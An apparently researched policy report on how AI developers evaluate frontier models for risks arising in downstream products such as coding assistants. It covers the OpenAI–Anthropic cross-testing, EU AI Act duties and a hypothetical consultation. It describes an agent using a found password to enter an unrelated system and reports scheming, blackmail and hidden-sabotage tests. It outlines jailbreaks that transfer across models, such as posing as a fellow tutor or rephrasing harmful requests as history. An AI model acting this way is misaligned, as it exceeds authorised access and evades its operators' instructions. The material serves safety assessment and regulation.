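OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models and its own obeyed the right instructions, resisted attacks, stated facts accurately and avoided scheming. The Claude models were as good as OpenAI's best, or slightly better, at following a company's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. With web browsing turned off, they refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 answered far more of these questions and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. In the scheming tests, which put each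 model through 13 scenarios 100 times, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Bowman and colleagues had built their main scaffold for Claude. The scaffold put tool calls in the text of the conversation instead of using the separate mechanism in OpenAI's API, and it did not preserve a model's reasoning between turns. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which the researchers attributed to their own setup.

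The lost reasoning also makes SHADE-Arena's results harder to interpret. Claude models completed more of the hidden harmful tasks than OpenAI's models did, which made them appear more dangerous. But Anthropic attributed most of the difference to how well each model could work in a scaffold that discarded its reasoning. ARC Prize later found that GPT-6 Astra performed much better in a scaffold that kept its reasoning, which makes this explanation plausible.

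OpenAI's comparison had a different problem, which was that it made OpenAI's own models look weaker than they would be in a well-designed product. OpenAI's API lets a company that builds on a model add a "developer message", which takes priority over anything the user writes. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left these messages out of the main comparison to treat the models equally. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding a developer message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98.

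Automatic grading introduced further errors. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguised versions, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with disabilities without saying so. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully and fairly.

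These problems affect rankings more than individual findings. If GPT-4.1 gives detailed help with an attack when tested in an awkward scaffold, that shows it can give such help, whatever its score relative to Claude. Bowman and colleagues recommend reading their blackmail scenarios the same way, as proof that the behaviour can occur. An assessor could use such a finding immediately, but would still need to know whether the filters that OpenAI relaxed for the test would have blocked the answer in normal use.

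OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as those in which a model might report its operator to the press, and thought that standard scaffolding would make another round easier. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and each company has to test models it doesn't know well.

### Talks about a second round

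The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, which relied on that report, said the contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep data from the tests. That promise might have made surprising results difficult to recheck later.

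Reports conflict on what happened next. Mint described the talks as still under way, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) said on 22 September that the details could still change. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the companies had abandoned the deal after it reached the contract stage. The Information's own summary places the idea in "the recent past", which fits Ehsan's version better. None of these reports describes a completed second round.

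The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would model it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. A common standard could remove some of the differences in scaffolds and grading that weakened the 2025 comparison, but the plan does not show that the companies will test each other's models again.

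### Attacks that work on several models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. The same jailbreak may work on models from different companies, so a developer that learns of one from a rival can test it on its own model the same day, without having to trust the rival's account. But it has no similar way to check a rival's report of how often customers skip approval prompts.

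OpenAI's tutoring test provides some evidence that attacks transfer. OpenAI tried to talk the models into revealing the answer to a maths problem. Seven far-fetched attempts, such as telling the model it had won "Tutor of the Month", failed against every model. But OpenAI also published a random sample of prompts that had each defeated at least five of seven models. The most effective prompt defeated six. It was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor who was evaluating the model's teaching. (OpenAI names only six models in the exercise, so the seven presumably include a Claude model with its reasoning turned off.)

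Another simple attack worked on forbidden questions, whereas a maths answer is harmless. It rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past, for example by asking how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors. The two Claude models were more vulnerable to this attack than to any other, but it worked more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also got detailed advice from o4-mini in at least one case, while o3 resisted it better.

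The evidence shows that attacks transfer between models, but not how often. OpenAI drew its sample from prompts that had already worked against most of the models, and did not report what share of all attacks these prompts represented. In the same exercise, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had devised to break OpenAI's own models. The Claude models resisted them slightly better than o3 and much better than the other models tested, which suggests that transfer is incomplete.

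The two best models in the tutoring test also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a message citing a programme director, but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had just changed. o3 did the reverse. A developer that tested only the attacks known to work on its own model would have missed the attacks the other developer was most familiar with.

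A model can also resist an attack for a reason that won't last. The Claude models sometimes resisted attacks in less widely used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them. A later model that understood these languages could lose this protection even if its safety training stayed the same. A rival whose model already understands them may have seen the attacks succeed, and could warn the developer before the new model's release.

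### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Publishing a working jailbreak also gives it to attackers, so developers have a reason to share it privately. The Frontier Model Forum is the best-documented channel for doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information.

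The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. At the start, only member companies could take part.

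The Forum says that its members have used the agreement. Its February 2026 update mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and says that the exchanges helped members make their models safer. It doesn't say how many items they exchanged or identify a safeguard that a company changed as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter observed in a discussion titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

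Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Distillation is partly a safety concern, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also lose customers to such copies, so their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would share information when only safety was at stake.

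Several Forum members sell coding assistants, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Cursor trains its own model, but it is not among the six members that the Forum's director named in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but in its update it did not name any or say whether a company like Cursor would qualify.

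Membership in the Forum would not necessarily give an assessor the usage data it needs from a coding-assistant maker. For example, the share of users who let an agent run commands without approval does not fit the Forum's public definitions of a vulnerability, threat or capability. Companies might interpret these categories more broadly in private, but competition law limits what rivals can safely tell each other, and Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on that law.

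### When one model can stand in for another

Developers can save work if they have already assessed a similar model. Suppose a developer has fully assessed one model, found its risk acceptable, and then made a smaller version with the same safeguards and no new abilities. The developer can reasonably argue, without repeating every test, that the smaller version is no more dangerous. The Code calls the first model a "safe reference model" and the second a "similarly safe or safer model".

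The argument needs two separate claims. If *R*(new) and *R*(ref) are the risks of the new model and the reference, and *L* is the highest risk the developer will accept, then it has to show that

*R*(new) ≤ *R*(ref) and *R*(ref) ≤ *L*.

A comparison of the two models can support only the first claim. The second depends on a thorough assessment of the reference model, so the Code requires the signatory to have enough visibility into that model. If the model belongs to a rival, the signatory needs access to everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds).

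A developer has all this for its own earlier models, but competitors rarely give it to each other. The parameters are among a company's most valuable secrets, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying the company. Even in the unusually cooperative 2025 exercise, each company got only API access with some filters relaxed. Anthropic could not run tests that depended on OpenAI's private reasoning text. The terms reported in 2026 were again limited to API access.

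Independent evaluators can get much more access to a provider's models than competing developers can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research saved versions of its models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic planned to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, but excluded information about the models' architecture. Anthropic is unlikely to give OpenAI its models' parameters if it withholds their architecture from an evaluator that doesn't compete with it.

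A rival's announcement that it found its model acceptable isn't enough to establish the second inequality either. Developers choose their own limits under the Code, so the rival may have accepted more risk than the assessor would. It may also have relied on filters that the assessor doesn't have.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can download the parameters. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a study of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, another company's open-weight model. A developer could test such a model as intensively as its own but might still know little about the training data. However, the developer could not assume that the result would be an acceptable reference, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

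A developer can still make weaker comparisons without knowing a rival's secrets. It can run the same tests on its own model and the rival's through their APIs to find out which performs better in a given scaffold. In work that Anthropic published with participants in its fellowship programme, researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had to choose between competing principles. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. Similar scores on a capability test are therefore a poor reason to assume that models will behave similarly.

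A developer can also argue that its release adds little risk because a comparably capable model is already on the market. This may be true, but it doesn't show that either model is safe. If the rival relied on the same argument for its own release, perhaps neither company has established that the risk is acceptable.

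## What do laws and codes of practice require?

EU law requires a model developer to assess risks that depend partly on the products other companies build on its model, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to consult those companies. The Code of Practice adds that tests should resemble the expected use and that the developer should explain its assumptions about that use. A developer can do some of this without consulting those companies, but it would struggle to do all of it well.

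Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use. It doesn't specify where developers should get information about use. The Code fills in some of the detail. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance in another adequate way, and the Code states that, even for signatories, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

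The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Cursor are not on the list. Most signatories probably have no duties under the safety chapter, because its drafters said in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules for systemic risk.

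### What the Code says about outside companies

The wording of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* shows how binding each clause is. In the recitals at the beginning, signatories "recognise" principles. The measures and appendices set out what signatories "will" do, and these are duties for a company that has signed. Many duties come with examples, but a signatory can usually fulfil the duty without using a particular example. The table sorts the clauses that matter most for consultation.

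| Clause | Content | Status | Limited by what the signatory knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | Assessments should consider the software around the model | Principle | No, the test is what is reasonably foreseeable |
| Recital (e) | Cooperation with application providers is important | Principle | No |
| Measure 3.1 | Gather information that is not tied to one model | Duty | No |
| Measure 3.1, list of methods | Expert interviews, market analyses | Examples | No |
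| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Duty | No |
| Appendix 3.2 | Match tests to the expected use context | Duty | Partly |
| Measure 7.3 | Explain assumptions and uncertainties about use and integration | Duty | No |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the report if the case for accepting the risk weakens | Duty | Yes, it needs reasonable grounds to believe this |
| Measure 7.6, list of grounds | Material changes in use or integration | Example | Yes |
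| Measure 10.1 | Document how products integrate the model | Duty | Yes |

Recital (e) comes closest to calling for consultation. In it, signatories recognise that cooperation with licensees, application providers and companies that modify the model is important when assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information", with proportionate protection for sensitive material. A signatory doesn't breach the Code merely by having no such agreements. But under another recital, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore draw on recital (e) when it decides what a vague word such as "appropriate" requires.

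Measure 3.1 of the Code requires signatories to gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk, as broadly and deeply as the risk warrants. Its example methods include expert interviews and market analyses. An engineer at a coding-assistant company could be one of the experts interviewed. The Code's example of market analysis, however, is research into the capabilities of other models, not into how customers use models. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to use what they learn when designing their tests.

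The Code defines model-independent information as information that isn't tied to a specific model but can help in assessing several. A developer could therefore ask Cursor under Measure 3.1 how often programmers let agents work unattended. Information about how the developer's own latest model behaves in Cursor would fall under other measures, such as those on identifying risks and on monitoring. Signatories have to consider both kinds of information, so the classification changes little in practice, but Measure 3.1, the measure that mentions interviews, doesn't cover some of the most useful questions.

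Appendix 3.2 is more demanding. Signatories must match the model's expected use context in their tests, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools. They work out that context from the integrations "planned or considered" for the model. They also take into account integrations that companies currently use for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

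If a developer knows that its previous model runs in Cursor, it can hardly rule out that Cursor will offer the new model too, so it should test the new model with comparable tools and permissions. It doesn't need Cursor's own scaffold, because the Code requires only equivalence. It could build an imitation from Cursor's public documentation, but would have to guess at anything Cursor keeps private, such as how the scaffold chooses which files to show the model.

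The Code doesn't say who must have "planned or considered" an integration. If only the developer's plans count, the developer need only ask its own product team. If customers' plans also count, it would have to ask customers too, and the clause would come close to a duty to consult. The narrower reading seems more natural in a document that binds only model developers, but the wording allows both.

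Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must describe how people are expected to use the model. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also explain "uncertainties and assumptions" about the model's use and its integration into products. A signatory that assumes programmers read most commands before approving them, for example, would have to state that assumption. Under Measure 7.2, the report must name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. But the signatory doesn't have to say whether it checked its assumptions with a company that would know if they were correct.

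The report must also mention any outside advice that influenced the decision to release the model. A developer that relied on advice from Cursor would therefore leave a record of it for the regulator. If a developer consulted nobody, it would report that no outside input informed its decision, which is not a failing under the Code.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a material change in the model's use or integrations. If a popular assistant replaces manual approval with a classifier, that could qualify, depending on how heavily the original case relied on manual approval. To update the report, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment, but it can reuse parts that are still valid.

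Signatories also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. "Affordances" roughly means what the model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. The word may not cover a change in how carefully users supervise the same tools, so a developer might claim the exception even though its customers have become less careful.

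Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how products integrate the model and how the software components feed into each other, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". They must keep this description for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request.

### Does the Code reward developers for not asking?

Some of these duties cover only what a signatory knows, so a developer might be better off knowing less. Suppose a developer that is about to release a model asks a coding-assistant company how it uses comparable models. It learns that the company runs several copies in parallel, without approval prompts, in a scaffold that preserves their reasoning. Unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model, it now has to match this setup in its tests. The tests become more expensive, and they may show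 that the model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards.

Because the second developer doesn't ask, it never hears of an arrangement. The part of Appendix 3.2 about similar models doesn't apply to an arrangement the developer doesn't know about, and Measure 10.1 doesn't require the developer to document it. The second developer therefore does less work than the first, and its model may look safer.

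Other duties make this strategy less attractive. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must also use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid "under-elicitation", or failing to bring out everything a model can do. The listed techniques include adapting the scaffold and tools. Signatories must also be as skilled at drawing out dangerous abilities as relevant attackers could be. Neither duty depends on knowing a particular customer, so a developer that tested an agentic model only in a poor scaffold could breach the Code even if it didn't know Cursor existed.

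The developer also has to disclose its uncertainties, under Measure 7.3, and allow for them in its safety margin. This could give it a reason to ask a coding-assistant company what share of sessions runs without approval. Suppose again that an agent proposes a dangerous command with probability *p*, and that users who review commands catch 90% of dangerous ones. If the developer doesn't know the share, the probability that a dangerous command goes ahead could be anywhere from 0.1*p* to *p*, and a cautious assessor would use *p*. If the company credibly reported a share of 25%, the estimate would fall to about 0.33*p*.

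In this example, asking cuts the cautious estimate by two-thirds. But the developer chooses its own safety margin, which the Code requires only to be "appropriate". A developer that made an optimistic assumption and added a small margin would gain nothing from asking unless the AI Office challenged it.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to monitor a model's capabilities and effects after release. They have to take account of eleven example methods, including collecting feedback from end users, watching public software repositories and holding frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders. None of the examples explicitly mentions application providers. The requirement is firmer for a signatory's own products, where it must monitor the model. Anthropic therefore has to monitor Claude in Claude Code, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to find out what happens in Cursor.

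The standard could become stricter as practice changes. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test models, describe how harm could occur and estimate the risk. If several leading developers began collecting scaffolds and usage rates from application providers, and their estimates improved, a developer that still relied on guesses would have more trouble defending its methods. Few consultations have been published so far, so the AI Office has little established practice to point to. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, exists to make the application of the Code more consistent, so it could take up the question.

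Signatories therefore seem to have a real but limited incentive not to ask. A signatory can't plausibly claim that it didn't expect programmers to use its model in agents that run commands, because Cursor and its rivals are public products and recital (b) refers to what is reasonably foreseeable. But a signatory can avoid learning less visible details, such as the private parts of a scaffold or the share of sessions that run without approval. The Code may then require the signatory to do little more than admit that it doesn't know.

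The drafters had a practical reason to limit some duties to integrations the developer knows about. A developer may have thousands of customers, many of whom use its model through cloud hosts, and couldn't describe every product built on it. The Code doesn't require developers to make reasonable enquiries of their largest customers, though that duty would have been easier to fulfil.

### How far a code for models extends to products

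A model developer could object that it should only have to evaluate its model. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the developer doesn't control other companies' products. It might spend months testing a product that changes the following week. If a product is dangerous because its maker removed the approval prompts, the developer could reasonably argue that the maker should be responsible.

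The final Code partly reflects this argument. Recital (b) says that the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems", but adds that their assessments should include the system architecture, other software and computing resources that they can reasonably foresee, because these influence what the model does and whether safeguards work. Appendix 3.2 makes part of this principle a duty. The final text therefore keeps the surrounding system in the evaluation but does not require signatories to test every finished product.

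The safety chapter's drafters said they had incorporated several rounds of feedback from model developers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The ARC Prize and METR comparisons of scaffolds support the drafters' result. A test of "the model alone" would have been hard to define, since even ARC Prize's neutral test used a scaffold. The Code allows a simple scaffold where one is enough, because it calls for equivalent conditions rather than the same product.

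The Code also requires tests to have "external validity", meaning that the results should be a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. A signatory can show this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real one. For a coding assistant, the signatory therefore has to know something about the environment where the assistant is used.

### Which way information moves under the AI Act

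The AI Act's most explicit rules for exchanging information along the value chain mostly serve application providers, the companies that build the products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires model developers to give these providers documentation. The documentation must help application providers meet their own duties under the Act, although developers may protect their trade secrets. The article does not require application providers to tell developers how they use the model.

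According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code's Transparency chapter, signatories publish contact details through which application providers can request documentation. Signatories then have 14 days to provide what is necessary, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. A developer can learn from such a request that a particular company plans to use its model. The developer could send questions back with the documents, but the company wouldn't have to answer them. Open-weight developers are exempt from the documentation duty if their licence is free and open-source and they publish the required details, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

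Article 25 of the AI Act creates stronger duties to cooperate, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include products for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. Paragraph 4 (European Commission, *Article 25*) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies part of it to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, added an explicit reference to suppliers of AI models to this paragraph. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

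Most coding assistants aren't high-risk systems, because writing software is not in itself one of the listed purposes. An assistant can become part of one if somebody changes its purpose. If an employer adapts a coding assistant to rank job applicants, for example, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original maker has to cooperate with it. After the Omnibus, this duty explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The maker can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

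The model developer and the assistant's maker help the employer comply, but even in this case Article 25 doesn't require the employer to report back to them on how the ranking tool works. The companies could add that requirement to their written agreement. From the agreement, the model developer would at least learn that its model is part of a high-risk system, which it might not otherwise know.

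One possible reform would extend Article 25(4) to all products and make the information flow in both directions. Schnurr's arguments about the existing rule suggest caution. He argues that duties designed for high-risk systems shouldn't become general requirements for every supplier of AI components, and that suppliers might withhold their products if they find the duties uncertain or excessive. The think tank CERRE published his paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he states that the views are his own. His objections are weaker against a narrow duty that covers only a few large application providers.

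The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, developers are unlikely to gain much experience with agreements under Article 25(4).

### What the Commission can demand

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier. Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

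Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The Commission can also send a request when its scientific panel of independent experts asks for information the panel needs for its work.

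All these requests go to the provider of the model concerned. The Commission could ask OpenAI what it knows about how coding assistants use GPT-6 Astra, and which companies it consulted to find out. It couldn't use Article 91 to ask Cursor the same question about Astra. Cursor also trains its own model, Composer, and the Commission might be able to question it about that if Composer counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases.

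The Act gives authorities other powers over AI systems, but Articles 91 and 92 concern models and their developers. This leaves the Commission with much the same gap in information as the developer. If OpenAI truthfully replies that it doesn't know how many Cursor users skip approval prompts, the Commission can't use Article 91 to get the number from Cursor. Article 91 requires a developer to supply information, but doesn't clearly require it to collect new information from its customers.

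Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it received from the provider under Article 91 isn't enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert under Article 90. In either case, it first consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.

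This access covers the model but not another company's scaffold. The AI Office could ask the assistant's maker to help voluntarily. It could also buy a subscription and test the model through the assistant, but it would then have the same blind spots as a rival developer doing the same.

### What application providers can complain about

Article 89 gives application providers the right to complain to the European Commission that a model developer has infringed the Act. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before enforcement was due to begin, explains that complaints may concern Articles 53 to 55, so they can cover missing documentation, the copyright policy or the summary of training data. For models with systemic risk, they can also cover evaluations, risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious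 incidents.

Suppose Cursor believed that a developer had tested its model without any of the tools that coding assistants normally provide. Cursor could complain that the risk assessment was inadequate and include its own test results as evidence. Articles 53 to 55 give Cursor no right to be consulted, so a complaint about not being consulted would have to argue that this had made the evaluation or the assessment worse.

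A complaint has to explain why the company qualifies as an application provider, give reasons for alleging an infringement and include enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a company can't complain anonymously. That could deter a company that depends on the developer for its main product. Individuals who work with model developers can use a separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymous reports.

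The complaints channel in Article 89 is also only for suspected breaches of the law, so a coding-assistant company cannot use it to report a dangerous trend if it has no reason to think the developer did anything illegal. The Code requires signatories to tell application providers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but a worrying trend may never become a serious incident.

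### American laws and guidance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also lets developers decide whether to consult AI providers. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply and how they use third parties to assess both. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Because these provisions concern evaluation, a developer could comply by hiring a testing company without consulting AI providers, such as the maker of a coding assistant.

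New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both laws make developers disclose more about their own methods, which could reveal that a developer had not asked anyone how its model is used. Neither sets up a general exchange of information between model developers and application providers.

The clearest reference to consultation is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The framework recommends that organisations consult domain experts, users, affected communities and "AI actors" outside the team that built or deployed a system, to support their risk assessments. NIST uses "AI actors" for people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life, which would include the maker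 of a coding assistant.

NIST's recommendation is broader than anything in Measure 3.1 but easier to satisfy. NIST lets each organisation decide how much to consult, based on its tolerance for risk. The framework also refers to people outside the team, who may still work for the same company, so a developer that sells its own coding assistant could consult the colleagues who run it without consulting any rival.

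## How is a consultation run, and what must each side disclose?

Model developers already work with some customers before a release, mostly to improve the model and prepare its launch. They often give early access to selected companies, which try the model in their own products, report faults and compare it with the one they already use. The launch announcement may then quote a few of these companies, including makers of coding assistants.

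A customer's testimonial in a release announcement suggests that the customer has run the model in its own scaffold, and so probably knows more about the model than the announcement contains. But the developer chooses whom to quote, and is unlikely to choose a customer who had a serious failure, such as the model deleting a test project. The quotations usually praise the model's speed or the quality of its code. A developer could also use early access for its risk assessment if it asked customers about failures and considered their answers before deciding on the release. Testimonials don't show whether developers do this.

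### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

None of the criteria specifically covers consulting the companies that build on a model. Several concern other outsiders, and most companies scored poorly on them. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties check or contribute to its test procedures. Eleven companies scored zero on seeking public or regulatory guidance about how much risk to accept, while Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and to information shared through industry forums.

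Some companies did much better at sharing information. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for sharing it with other companies and governments, and Amazon scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores on this criterion to companies that gathered information from outsiders but shared none with them. A developer could therefore score well without asking its customers anything. Similarly, a developer may send customers excellent documentation without getting any information back from them.

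When the frameworks describe asking people about risks, those people are mostly outside experts or the company's own staff. Nvidia interviews its engineering teams about early signs of risk, and xAI says it may survey its employees. The criterion closest to consultation is whether a company has a process for discovering new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% on it, and most of the other companies scored 10% or less.

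Stelling and colleagues assessed only published commitments, so they could have missed companies that regularly consult their customers without having promised to. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation that produced the study, helped G42 write its framework.

Voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to the idea. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each company take on the parts of a risk assessment for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the value chain. By that principle, a coding-assistant maker would count how often its users skip approval, the model developer would test what the model can do, and someone would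 still have to combine the results.

### A hypothetical consultation

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer plans to release a new model through its API in eight weeks. In the developer's tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few runs, it also found a password in a project's files and used it to log in to a system unrelated to its task.

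The developer therefore wants to assess two risks. The first is the cyber risk that attackers will use coding assistants built on the model to break into companies. The second is the loss-of-control risk that an agent with a legitimate task will enter systems that nobody authorised it to use.

Before contacting anyone, the developer writes down the decision it has to make. It could release the model on its usual terms, require products to use a sandbox whenever an agent runs without approval, or require a sandbox in every session. The sandbox would block connections to any system the user hasn't listed. The developer leans toward the middle option. Knowing the options and which one it favors helps it discard questions whose answers couldn't affect the choice, such as how satisfied customers are with the previous model.

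The developer then chooses three coding-assistant makers that differ. Maker A has millions of users and trains its own models. Maker B accesses the model through a cloud host and sells to banks, which require their programmers to review most commands. Maker C is small, and its customers often leave several agents running overnight. If the developer had consulted only its three largest customers, it might have missed the overnight agents.

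The consultation also has to reach the right people at each company. A sales contact probably doesn't know how the permission system works. The developer needs to talk to the engineer who runs that system, someone who investigates misuse, and a lawyer who can approve the release of data.

### What to ask

The table gives the questions, the evidence that would support an answer, and the step of the assessment that would use it.

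| Question | Evidence requested | Assessment step |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses or failures of earlier models surprised you? | Short descriptions without customer names | Identifying risks |
| What can an agent reach by default, and what can users add? | Default settings, list of tools, product version | Writing scenarios |
| How does the new model behave in your scaffold? | Results of every run on an agreed set of tasks, including failed runs | Testing |
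| How many sessions run with approval, in a sandbox, or with neither? | Monthly counts for each group, and the total | Estimating probability |
| How often has an agent tried to log in to a system outside its task? | Count of known cases, how the company searched for them, and selected logs | Estimating probability |
| How long does it take to notice and stop such an agent? | Times from past incidents, or an estimate marked as one | Estimating severity |
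| Which safeguards will be on when you launch the model? | Written launch settings | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| Which changes would make these answers wrong? | List of planned changes and a named contact | Monitoring after release |

Each count needs a definition. One company may count a new session each time the user opens the program, while another may count all use within a day as one session. The developer should also ask the makers to mark each answer as a measurement, an estimate or an opinion, and to say so if they don't know. Otherwise an engineer's guess could appear in the assessment as a statistic.

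Schnurr, writing about suppliers to high-risk AI systems, warns that they could face many broad or speculative questions. He suggests that a customer should ask only for what it needs to meet a specific duty, but may ask for more if the supplier's component has a large influence on the risk. Following this advice, the developer in the example could drop any question for which it can't fill in the last column, and could ask Maker A for more detail than it asks of a company with a few hundred users.

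### What each side discloses

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model or build scaffolds around it may be unable to identify the resulting risks if they know too little about the model itself. The developer therefore has to tell these companies about the model before they can answer its questions well.

The developer gives the three makers access to the unreleased model through its API. It tells them which safeguards it plans to add and what the model can do, including that the model has used passwords it found. The developer describes the scenarios it is worried about and explains who will see the makers' answers. It should also promise not to train on the data they send during the tests.

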